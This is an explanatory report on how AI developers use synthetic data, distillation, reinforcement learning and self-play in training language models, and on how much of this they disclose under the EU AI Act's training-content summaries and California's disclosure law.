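# Synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning at leading AI developers: what is public and what is secret

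## How AI models come to learn from material made by AI

A large language model produces text one piece at a time. Its abilities come from training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (its parameters) so that the output fits a target more closely. At first the target was almost always human-written text. Developers now also train models on text from earlier models and on a model's own attempts during training.

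Synthetic data is training material that an AI model wrote or altered. In the course lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert defines it as data "generated in some part from another AI model" and calls this definition very broad. It covers both an essay that a model wrote from a one-line instruction and a human essay that a model only rephrased. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI made more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for a single family of models. A token is a word or part of a word, and at roughly 100,000 tokens per book, 8 trillion tokens is about 80 million books.

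### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. The model receives the opening of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then raises the probability of the token that actually follows, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review commissioned by governments, describes the result as a "base model" with a broad store of information. It can continue a text, but it is not yet a dependable assistant.

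*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) is the most complete public account of a current training run. The team, at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six models along with their training data and code. It pretrained four of the six on 22 trillion tokens and the largest on about 15 trillion. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic. The model learns from a synthetic algebra lesson the same way it learns from a web page, by predicting the next token.

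Many developers now insert a stage called mid-training between pretraining and the final stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining, longer than the fine-tuning that follows, and richer in specialised material such as code and mathematics. *OctoThinker* (2025) says the word may have first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and lists using large-scale synthetic data among the stage's purposes. Mid-training for *K2-Horizon* covered about 1.9 trillion tokens, increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 32,000 tokens to 512,000, and introduced records of AI agents working through tasks with tools. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean and English model, describes a mid-training stage of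 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80% of them synthetic.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or agent. One part, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token prediction on examples of good answers to requests. The other main part is reinforcement learning, where the model makes its own attempts and training favours those that score well. AI is used at almost every point in post-training. Lambert describes models writing the requests and the example answers, judging which of two answers is better, and checking solutions. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran reinforcement learning separately in five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. It then merged the five resulting models into one and finished with a round of supervised fine-tuning.

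This order is only a convention. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a synthetic corpus, derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, that combines all the stages into one. The models in that work are small (the largest has 13 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active at a time), so it doesn't show whether the same would work for the largest models. But it does show that the meaning of "pretraining data" depends on where a developer chooses to separate pretraining from later stages.

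### One textbook, four methods

Suppose that a developer owns an algebra textbook and wants a new model to learn from it.

The simplest option is to have an existing model rewrite the book, perhaps as a study guide or a conversation between two pupils, and add this synthetic data to the training text. The mathematics still comes from the textbook, but the model supplies the wording and the order of explanation. The K2 Team did much the same with worked solutions to mathematics problems. A model turned them into 566 billion tokens of "educational content that teaches the concepts and methods used" and another 1.5 trillion tokens of dialogue in five styles. The team did not check most of its synthetic pretraining text for correctness. It reasoned that a document with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict filtering would discard those and make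 the data less varied.

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) works through the exercises, and a smaller one (the student) trains on the solutions. Lambert distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the older, technical sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "x = 3" a 70% chance and "x = −3" a 20% chance, the student learns both figures. In the everyday sense, the student trains only on the teacher's text. The difference matters to outsiders because anyone who can question a chatbot can collect its text, but few can see its probabilities. The student is not always smaller than the teacher. The solutions in *K2-Horizon* came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the largest model in the family has 375 billion parameters, more than both teachers combined.

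In reinforcement learning (RL), the new model tries each exercise itself, usually several times, instead of learning from a worked solution. A verifier then scores the attempts. The verifier can be a program that compares the final answer with the answer key, a set of software tests, a proof checker, or another model acting as judge. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the common case, in which a correct solution scores 1 and any other scores 0.

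Training changes the model by comparing the scores of different attempts at the same question. In the lecture *RL for LLMs*, OpenAI researcher Brown notes that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question during training. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. (Practical algorithms rescale the numbers, but the idea is the same.) If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so exercises need to be neither too easy nor too hard. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, found that several wanted a success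 rate of at least 2 to 3%.

In the algebra example, a pupil who reaches the right number by bad reasoning gets full marks if the marker looks only at the last line. The method has the same weakness. Liu writes in *Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on Brown's talk, that the reward may cover only the final answer, while the useful behaviour is spread over many earlier steps.

An algebra exercise needs only a question for the model and an answer key for the developer. To practise repairing software, however, a model needs a faulty program, a way to run commands, and tests that show whether the repair worked. The task, tools and verifier together are called an environment. Practitioners use the term inconsistently, and Barber and Denain distinguish tasks from environments because one imitation spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

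The model may eventually master every exercise it has been given. In self-play, one copy of the model can then set new problems for another. The setter might earn a reward for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time, and the solver for each correct answer. More generally, self-play is reinforcement learning in which a model's opponents or tasks come from copies of itself or from models being trained alongside it.

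### Where the methods overlap

These four overlap. Reinforcement learning produces synthetic data as it runs, because a model writes the attempts that the verifier scores. Barber and Denain describe developers putting successful attempts from RL environments back into mid-training as examples to imitate. Developers also use verifiers outside reinforcement learning. The K2 Team used small programs to check whether model-written answers obeyed instructions such as a word limit, discarded the failures, and put the rest into pretraining. In *LegoEnv* (2026), a system that builds practice environments automatically, the same verifier first filters the environments and then supplies the reward.

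On-policy distillation combines distillation with reinforcement learning. The student writes its own attempt, as in reinforcement learning, and the teacher then grades every token, whereas a verifier would give the whole attempt one score. Lambert observes that this makes the feedback much denser.

A set of 8.1 million tutoring dialogues in *K2-Horizon* is harder to classify. Two copies of GPT-OSS-120B played teacher and student. The teacher could see the reference answer and asked leading questions, and the student, which could not see it, tried again until the teacher accepted the solution. The dialogues became pretraining text for other models, which makes them synthetic data and, in the everyday sense, distillation. The process closely resembles self-play, except that neither copy changed as a result. A useful test is which model's parameters change, and whether they change in response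 to a score or an example.

Outsiders often cannot apply that test, and some suppliers cannot either. Barber and Denain asked the founder of a company that sells environments whether customers used them for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation. The founder called the question "pretty hard to answer".

### AlphaGo Zero and the hope it raised

The best-known success of self-play is in the board game Go. The London company DeepMind trained earlier versions of its AlphaGo program to imitate moves from 100,000 games between strong amateurs, then had them play against themselves, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017). AlphaGo Zero trained without the human games, starting with the rules and placing its stones at random.

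Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain the loop that followed. A neural network suggested moves from the board position and estimated who would win. A search procedure used those suggestions to look further ahead and pick a better move than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, the network trained on the record, learning to predict both the moves and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger, so the next games were better training material. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had also overtaken AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

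The algebra example's parts are all here. The program's opponent is a copy of itself, the rules of Go are a perfect verifier, and the game records are synthetic data. The result was striking because the program found strategies that human players had missed, whereas a program that imitates people has no obvious way to become much better than they are. Silver and Hassabis already hoped to apply similar techniques to protein folding and new materials.

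Some researchers hope to do the same for general ability. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicted that agents would become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They argued that what human data can teach in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first large funding round (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The funding shows investors' confidence, but it isn't evidence that the method will work for general ability. Most human work lacks anything like the exact rules of Go, which determine the result of every game with almost no computation.

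Researchers can favor learning from experience and still oppose synthetic data. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants agents that learn continually from the world. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he and his co-founder Khurram Javed consider synthetic data "a big mistake".

### Scaling laws

Because a developer cannot train a very large model ten times to find out which data works best, it trains a series of small ones, records how performance changes with size, data or computing power, and fits a formula to the results. The developer then uses this formula, called a scaling law, to predict how a much larger model will perform.

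In *K2-Horizon*, the data mixture that did best in models with 1.5 billion parameters was the worst of three candidates in the fitted prediction for 32 billion. Mathematics and example answers help a small model quickly and then stop helping, while ordinary web text keeps helping as models grow. Synthetic data that helps a small model may therefore not help a large one, and the reverse is also possible.

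### Four levels of disclosure

A developer may disclose only that it uses one of these methods, or it may also disclose how the method works, how much it used the method to build the model, and what the method contributed to the result.

| Level | What an outsider would learn about the algebra textbook |
|---|---|
| Use | The developer trained on rewritten textbooks |
| Method | Which model did the rewriting, with what instructions, and which versions the developer threw away |
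| Amount | How many tokens of rewritten text went in, and what share of the training data they formed |
| Effect | How much worse at algebra the model would be without them |

Reaching one level does not guarantee reaching the next. The *Solar Open Technical Report* states that synthetic text made up 80% of mid-training, but that share does not measure how much the text contributed to the model's abilities. *K2-Horizon* reaches all four levels, although the fourth less firmly than the others. The team credits its largest gains to new and varied data, most of it synthetic, but predicts that its best and worst mixtures would differ by only about two points on its benchmark average at 32 billion parameters.

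An ingredient's effect is the most expensive thing to establish, because it requires a comparison with a model that didn't have the ingredient. The effect may also turn out to be small. *LegoEnv* compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on 1,516 environments. The pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, a gain too small to be statistically significant. At the other extreme, a developer that says only that it uses synthetic data has disclosed just the first level, and its statement would be true whether models had written 1% of the training text or nearly all of it.

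## What developers' official documents say about synthetic data

Since August 2025, any developer that releases a new general-purpose AI model in the European Union has had to state publicly whether it trained the model on synthetic data. All developers must answer the same questions on a standard form, though they otherwise choose how to describe their training. OpenAI and Anthropic both answer yes, and OpenAI also names some of the models that generated the data. Neither says how much synthetic data it used, and the form has no field for the amount.

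The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used in training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form and 34 paragraphs of guidance. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and developers must also publish one for models under open-source licences. It is due by the day the model reaches the EU market, or by 2 August 2027 for models that were there before 2 August 2025.

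### The form, field by field

After the names and dates, the developer gives the size of the training data by ticking one of three bands for each kind of material. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range and the top one has no upper limit, so the 22 trillion tokens of *K2-Horizon* and a training run ten times as large would fall in the same band. Developers may give more detail. For Apertus v1.5, an open model, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked the top band and added the exact figure, 17 trillion tokens.

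The second part of the form covers data sources, and it requires much more detail about some than others. A developer must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. It must also list the top 10% of the web domains it crawled, measured by volume of content. For material licensed from publishers, it only has to confirm that licences exist and tick the kinds of material. The third part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

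Synthetic data has its own section, with four required fields:

- whether the developer, or someone working for it, created synthetic data to train the model (yes or no);
- what kinds of material this was (text, images, audio, video);
- the names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated it, with links to their own summaries where available;
- information about any other models that generated it, including the developer's own unreleased ones.

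The section does not cover the number of synthetic tokens, their share of the training data, the training stage at which they were used or the instructions that produced them. The European Commission states in the notice that developers need not disclose the "exact mix and composition" of their sources. Of the four levels of disclosure, the form therefore covers use and one part of method, the identity of the models that generated the data.

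An earlier draft went further. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, presented it in January 2025 in *Template for summary of training data* (2025). Developers would have reported the overall size of their own synthetic data for each kind of material, and counted the synthetic datasets among those they took from others. In a 2024 consultation, companies had already told the Office that they opposed disclosing "precise composition/percentage". Rights holders and campaign groups wanted more than the draft offered, including the "data-cleaning standards" behind synthetic data. After taking comments from 111 organisations and individuals, the Office dropped the size field for synthetic data from the final template. But it also made another rule stricter, lowering the threshold for naming a public dataset from 5% to 3%.

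### What the size estimate can leave out

An instruction above the three bands on the form reads, "Dynamic datasets may be excluded from the estimation." The European Commission does not define "dynamic datasets" in the notice. The closest it comes is in the field for the latest date of data collection, where developers indicate whether the model is "continuously trained on new or dynamic data" after that date. This suggests that the term refers to material that keeps arriving, such as news articles or users' conversations.

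It is unclear whether the option also covers what a model writes during reinforcement learning. This could be a lot of text, since a model usually makes several attempts at each question. Developers could also leave it out because the size field covers data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model", when the attempts do not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic do not indicate whether they used the option, so their totals may or may not include such text. Both ticked the top size band, so including it would not change their answer.

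The synthetic-data section concerns training "directly on the outputs of another AI model", and the Commission gives distillation and AI feedback during reinforcement learning as examples. A model that practises on programming tasks and learns from software tests is training on its own output. Read literally, the section does not cover such training, and a developer that used no other synthetic data could tick "no". Self-play is harder to classify, because the notice gives no guidance on whether a copy of the same model counts as another model.

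The section also excludes the use of AI to "clean or enrich data". One of the examples is writing text descriptions of images, so a developer that had a model caption a billion photographs would not have to report the captions here. A developer could also classify a textbook rewritten by a model as enriched data. The more natural reading is that a new model trained on that textbook is training on another model's output, because it learns from the rewritten wording instead of the original. Synthetic datasets published by someone else belong in the section on public data. All these gaps could lead a developer that used synthetic data to answer "no", but none could produce a false "yes", so a "yes" on the form is much more informative than a "no".

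### How OpenAI and Anthropic answered

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model reached the EU market. OpenAI ticked the top band for text, images, audio and video, and reports synthetic data in all four. It generated this data with its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4", which may not be the full list.

The names are also imprecise. "GPT-5.6" covers at least three models, called Luna, Terra and Sol, and OpenAI does not specify which of them it used. It also does not link to their summaries, although the form requests links. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public register of these summaries run by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, has one for Luna but lists those for Terra and Sol as missing.

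OpenAI adds that it uses "specialized internal and third-party models", without naming them, where data for a domain, language, task or format is scarce. The examples these models generate may help teach reasoning, coding, instruction following and the handling of images and sound as well as text. They may also be used for safety and evaluation. This list of possible purposes does not show which of them mattered for GPT-6 Astra.

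Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is dated 23 July 2026. Anthropic also ticked the top band for text and images, but marked audio and video "not applicable". In the field for the names of generating models, Anthropic names only types, which are speech-to-text models, large language models and vision-language models. It lists speech-to-text models despite reporting no audio data, probably because some of the text began as recorded speech. In the field for other models, Anthropic states only that some synthetic data came from Anthropic models "not available on the market".

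So Anthropic used unreleased models to make training data, and OpenAI's "specialized internal" models were probably unreleased too. Outsiders cannot query an unreleased model or read a summary of its training data. If such a model trained on textbooks and then wrote lessons based on them, the next model's summary would count the lessons as synthetic data and might not mention the textbooks. The European Commission foresaw this problem, so its form requires a general description of what the unreleased model trained on, provided that the developer knows it and either rights holders need it or the developer would otherwise avoid the requirements of the other sections. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives this description, but both could argue that these conditions did not require them to.

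Data listed under other headings may also include machine-written text. In the section on user data, Anthropic states that it may use data from its employees' work with "internal-only model versions". Records of chatbot use usually contain the chatbot's replies, so an unreleased model's text may also reach a new model this way.

The documents contain almost nothing about reinforcement learning. Anthropic lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its types of text and images. OpenAI does not mention reinforcement learning, although it describes hiring experienced professionals to create data that represents real office work. Neither company mentions environments, verifiers or self-play. The form covers every stage of training with one set of answers, so readers can't tell at which stage the synthetic data was used. OpenAI's newest data is from 6 August 2026,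 four weeks before release, and Anthropic's is from July, the month of release. Data that recent probably went into post-training, but there is no way to know how much of it was synthetic.

These answers are brief partly because both companies gave less information than the form requires. It requires a list of crawled domain names, but OpenAI gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources", and Anthropic gives only kinds of site and endings such as .com and .org. Anthropic also gave less than the form requires about the names of the models that generated its synthetic data.

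### System cards and California's statements

Before these summaries appeared, the main official source was the system card, which some companies call a model card. Developers publish it with a new model to describe the model's testing, safeguards and, briefly, training. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any summaries on the EU form. Some companies had offered at most a paragraph or two on training data in their other documents.

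The last data source listed in Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is "AI-generated synthetic data", as quoted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* by Open Future, a European group that campaigns on digital policy. This brief mention puts Google at only the first level of disclosure. Google has since published a summary for the same model on the EU form.

California's Assembly Bill 2013 has a similar purpose. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their training data on their websites, including the sources, the number of data points, the presence of copyrighted or personal material, and synthetic data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this law with the EU's and finds it much weaker in practice. California has no standard form, so statements can vary from company to company. The law puts no agency in charge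 of enforcement, though the state's attorney general could bring a case under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In California, private plaintiffs would have to show that the missing disclosure itself lost them money, which is difficult.

Shen and colleagues also note that developers have a reason to stay vague, because a full statement could supply evidence for a copyright or privacy lawsuit that would cost far more than the penalty for saying too little. Naming the model that generated synthetic data carries a related risk. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models with its output, so a rival that named a GPT model might be admitting to a breach of contract. A strict duty to name generators could therefore discourage companies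 from training on the output of competitors' models, or encourage them to leave the names out.

### Grades, and the summaries nobody can find

The AI Accountability Lab both collects and grades the EU summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They chose six qualities after reviewing research on what makes technical documents good. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a grade for transparency. Accessibility and comprehension make up a grade for usefulness, meaning how well someone such as an author or a data-protection group could act on the document. Assessors check 242 separate points, 28 of which concern synthetic data and "other" sources combined.

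| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus v1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | Microsoft | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
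| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

The AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries by early December 2026. None from these seven large companies scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 received the only F, for usefulness. The best marks went mostly to small or publicly backed projects.

These grades are a poor guide to what developers disclose about synthetic data. GPT-6 Astra's document names three generators and Claude Opus 5's names none, yet the two are half a grade apart on transparency and equal on usefulness. A developer could also earn an A without revealing how much synthetic data it used, because the form that assessors grade has no field for the amount. Correctness is one of the six qualities graded, but people who have only the document cannot check it against the data.

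The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an older scorecard that compares companies across many subjects, has ten indicators about data, including its size and composition, according to Shen and colleagues. They criticize the index for leaving unclear what protection meeting each indicator would provide.

The AI Accountability Lab had found only five public summaries by 12 January 2026. The number rose sharply around the start of enforcement. The Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the figures for 7 August. By early December the Lab had found 80, with 46 missing. Developers had thus published about 66% of the summaries the Lab expected in August and about 63% in December.

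The list of missing summaries is preliminary. It includes any summary the researchers could not find, so some may exist but be hard to find on company websites. That would also be a failing, because the Commission wants summaries to be "clearly visible". Of the 46 missing summaries, 14 are for Google's models, six for Anthropic's and four for OpenAI's. One of OpenAI's four is for GPT-OSS, the family of open-weight models that the K2 Team used to write much of its synthetic data. A developer that trains on GPT-OSS output and tries to complete the form properly would have no summary to link to.

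### Enforcement so far

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the regulator, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

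Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. The Office had asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. It had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions. Virkkunen did not name them. A company that ignores a formal request receives another and then risks a fine.

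These requests for information are not findings that anyone broke the law, but they could somewhat improve what outsiders know about synthetic data. The Office may check whether a developer has completed the form correctly and may demand changes. It could presumably ask Anthropic to name the models on the market that generated its data, or ask OpenAI which versions of GPT-5.6 it used. It could not require a developer to add the share of synthetic data to its summary, because the form does not ask for it. The Commission would have to change the form first, and in the notice it reserves the right to review the form.

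### Would longer summaries help?

Developers have a reasonable case for giving short answers. The European AI Office recorded that companies in the 2024 consultation argued that detailed disclosure could weaken their competitive position and create security risks. Under the AI Act, regulators are to take account of trade secrets. The Office wanted companies to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe", and the Commission then chose to protect exactly how companies select data and train on it. The rules allow a company to keep its share of synthetic data secret.

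Critics blame the rules. Open Future had proposed a form with exact figures for size and composition, and it complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Office "settled for broad, approximate ranges". Tech Policy Press adds that well-funded companies should be able to do what smaller developers have done. This second argument is only partly convincing, because the Swiss AI Initiative already makes its training data public and so has no secret to lose by describing it. Its good grades show that a developer can complete the form well, but not that OpenAI could do so without losing anything.

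Shen and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether this kind of disclosure achieves its aims at all. They describe three gaps, one of which is between a law's goal and the information it requires. For example, an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book needs to be able to look up that book, and no current law provides for this. A general statement that the data includes copyrighted works is of little use to the author.

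The same test gives a mixed result for synthetic data. One of the European Commission's stated aims is a fairer market, in which companies can find out whether others have used their models for distillation. The form serves that aim when developers name the models that generated their data. Another aim is to let researchers study a model's limitations. To do so, they would need to know roughly how much of the training data came from other models and at what stage it was used, and the form provides neither.

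The second gap is between what the law requires and what anyone enforces. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with American food labels because campaigners for AI transparency often hold them up as an example. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this kind of checking, and between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data is harder to check, because a laboratory can test food, but access to a model is not enough to verify general statistics about its training data. Even if the form had a field for the share of synthetic data, outsiders would have to take the figure on trust unless a regulator inspected the records.

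The third gap is between disclosure and any change in behaviour. Companies can comply by publishing long, vague lists that nobody can use. They can also respond in ways that lawmakers did not intend. After the United States required labels to declare sesame, reports of sesame as an ingredient increased, since companies run little risk by declaring too much. A developer could likewise tick "yes" for synthetic data in every summary and list every possible purpose, which would be safe for the developer but tell readers very little. OpenAI's list of purposes that its models "may" serve already comes close to this.

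These problems don't justify abandoning the summaries. Shen and colleagues recommend standard forms, an agency with the money and authority to enforce them, and support for journalists, academics and charities who can interpret the results for the public. The EU now has a standard form and, in part, such an agency, and the AI Accountability Lab interprets the results. The missing field for amounts is a simpler problem than the ones they describe, because the AI Office had already drafted that field in January 2025.

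The table places three companies' documents against the four levels of disclosure, with the EU form as a baseline and *K2-Horizon* for comparison.

| Document | Use | Method | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU form (what it requires) | Yes or no, and kinds of material | Names of generating models on the market; information about others | Not required | Not required |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra summary | Yes: text, images, audio and video | Three named generators, other unnamed models, possible purposes | Not given | Not given |
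| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 summary | Yes: text and images | Types of model only, some of them unreleased | Not given | Not given |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro model card (list of data sources) | Yes | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| K2 Team, *K2-Horizon* | Yes | Named generators, formats, and which text went unchecked | About 10 trillion tokens | Best and worst data mixtures predicted to differ by about two points at 32 billion parameters |

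## Synthetic text in pretraining

Most public evidence on synthetic pretraining text comes from developers and universities that publish their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they use synthetic data, but their summaries do not separate pretraining from later stages. NVIDIA, Moonshot, Meta and the K2 Team have described how they make such text, and some have measured its effect. Their methods are similar enough to suggest how a closed developer probably makes synthetic text, but not how much it uses.

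### How developers make it

Developers usually start with web pages and sort them by quality using classifiers, small models trained to recognise, for example, educational writing. The K2 Team gave each of 7.75 billion web documents three classifier scores and assigned it to a tier by its highest score. The top tier held about 980 billion tokens, roughly 15% of the total. A developer can rephrase this tier to get more out of its best text, or lower tiers in the hope of improving them. NVIDIA began with the best text and later moved down a tier. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it applied five prompts to medium-high-quality pages from 110 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and generated 2.1 trillion new tokens.

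The developer then gives each passage to an existing model, the generator, with an instruction. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists five prompts used by NVIDIA, which ask for question-and-answer pairs, a condensed version, a Wikipedia-style paraphrase, a list of key facts, and a passage reorganised like a textbook. Suppose a page mentions in passing that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890. One version might ask when the bridge opened, and another might list the date among other facts about Scottish railways. Training on the same fact in several forms makes the new model more likely to recall it when a user asks in yet another form.

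Models that rewrite long documents tend to shorten them and lose details. For *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot therefore cut long texts into chunks, had a model rewrite the chunks in order with the earlier text as context, and joined the results.

Developers then filter the synthetic text. The K2 Team removed text that ended early, repeated itself in a loop or contained stray formatting markers, but mostly did not filter out errors of substance. Moonshot also compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with its source. Filters also make mistakes. NVIDIA translated foreign-language pages into English and kept those that its classifiers rated highly. After training had begun, it found that the classifiers had given high scores to some advertisements and everyday conversations.

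The developer also removes duplicates and any text that overlaps with the benchmarks used to test the model. The K2 Team deleted 88,625 documents because of benchmark overlap. Its tool looks for shared runs of words, so it cannot find paraphrased test questions, which a pipeline built on paraphrasing could easily produce. Niklaus and colleagues, mainly at the AI company Hugging Face, report that their rephrased text overlapped with benchmarks slightly less often than the web pages it came from (735 documents per billion tokens, against 841). This is weak reassurance, because rewording would lower the count even if the test questions were still there.

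Finally, the developer mixes the synthetic text with human text and shuffles the two together.

### What each kind of text can add

When a model rewrites a page, the facts come from the source, though the model sometimes adds claims of its own, which may be wrong. A model can also write without a source passage, perhaps from a single keyword, and then every fact comes from its training. Both methods are limited to facts about the world that were in the source or the model's training.

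However, both can add worked reasoning. The K2 Team had two models solve about 250 million mathematics problems and kept roughly 1.2 trillion tokens of solutions. These contain little information about the world, but they spell out thousands of steps that a human author would skip. The team's simplest method used a program instead of a generator. The program added questions, such as how often the letter "g" occurs in the text, to good web pages and computed the answers. The answers were already implicit in the page and took very little computation to produce.

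Microsoft's Phi models made textbook-style synthetic text well known. About 40% of the training mix for Phi-4, released in December 2024, was synthetic, and another 15% was rewritten web text. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft argued that synthetic data particularly helps reasoning once extra web text brings little benefit, but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact. One would expect both weaknesses when text relies on the generating model's memory.

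Repetition is the other weakness. A model prompted repeatedly for programming exercises writes much the same one each time. The K2 Team countered this by combining one of 1,304 algorithms with a random snippet of real code and random settings for difficulty, style and subject. The algorithms and settings alone allow about 66 billion combinations. This produced 259 million exercises, and even those about the same algorithm shared only about 1% of their five-token sequences. The model still ended 73% of the exercises by wishing the reader good luck, which the team had to strip out.

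Much of the team's synthetic text falls between rewriting existing documents and writing from scratch. The team collected about 6 million questions, retrieved eight relevant documents for each from an index of 994 million, and asked a model to write a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or a counterfactual argument that drew on them. This produced 3.18 trillion tokens. The team checked for repetition by measuring how much the text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. Text from an early version of the pipeline, which lacked retrieval and varied settings, compressed noticeably more than natural text, but text from the final version came close to matching it.

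The French company Pleias has taken synthetic pretraining furthest. It expanded the 58,698 Wikipedia articles mentioned earlier into 79.6 million samples with about 75 billion tokens, or nearly 1.3 million tokens per article. In *SYNTH*, its announcement of the dataset, the company says it trained two small models on fewer than 200 billion tokens of this text, a tenth to a fiftieth of the amount used for models with similar or lower scores. It calls one of them, Baguettotron, the best in its class on the main benchmarks.

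Niklaus and colleagues got much worse results from the same data. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Training on SYNTH gave an average score of 10.03 across 12 benchmarks, against 13.77 for DCLM, a well-filtered collection of web text, and 8.83 for low-quality web pages. Both findings can be true, because Pleias designed its data to train a small reasoning model from start to finish, while Niklaus and colleagues tested it as general pretraining text in a short run. SYNTH shows that a small model can reach good benchmark scores without ordinary web pages, but it gives little reason to think that a large general model could do without them.

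### Repeating good text or rephrasing it

Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of excellent reference text and wants to use it for 10 billion tokens of training. The developer could repeat the text ten times, but a common rule of thumb is that the first four or so passes are nearly as useful as new text and later ones are much less useful. Alternatively, the developer could have a generator write new versions of the text.

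Moonshot tested this choice by continuing to train an early version of Kimi K2 on Wikipedia text in three ways. It then evaluated each model on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Plan | Passes over the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original wording | 10 | 23.76% |
| Rephrase once and repeat | 10 | 27.39% |
| Rephrase ten times | 1 | 28.94% |

Rephrasing clearly raised the SimpleQA score, but the reason is unclear. Rephrasing the text once and repeating that version accounted for 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained. This gain may come from clearer wording or from knowledge that the generator added, and Moonshot did not separate these explanations. Using ten different versions added only another 1.5 points. The benefit of variety is less certain because SimpleQA has about 4,300 questions, so chance could easily move each score by 0.7 points. In practice, Moonshot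 rephrased each of its large collections at most twice.

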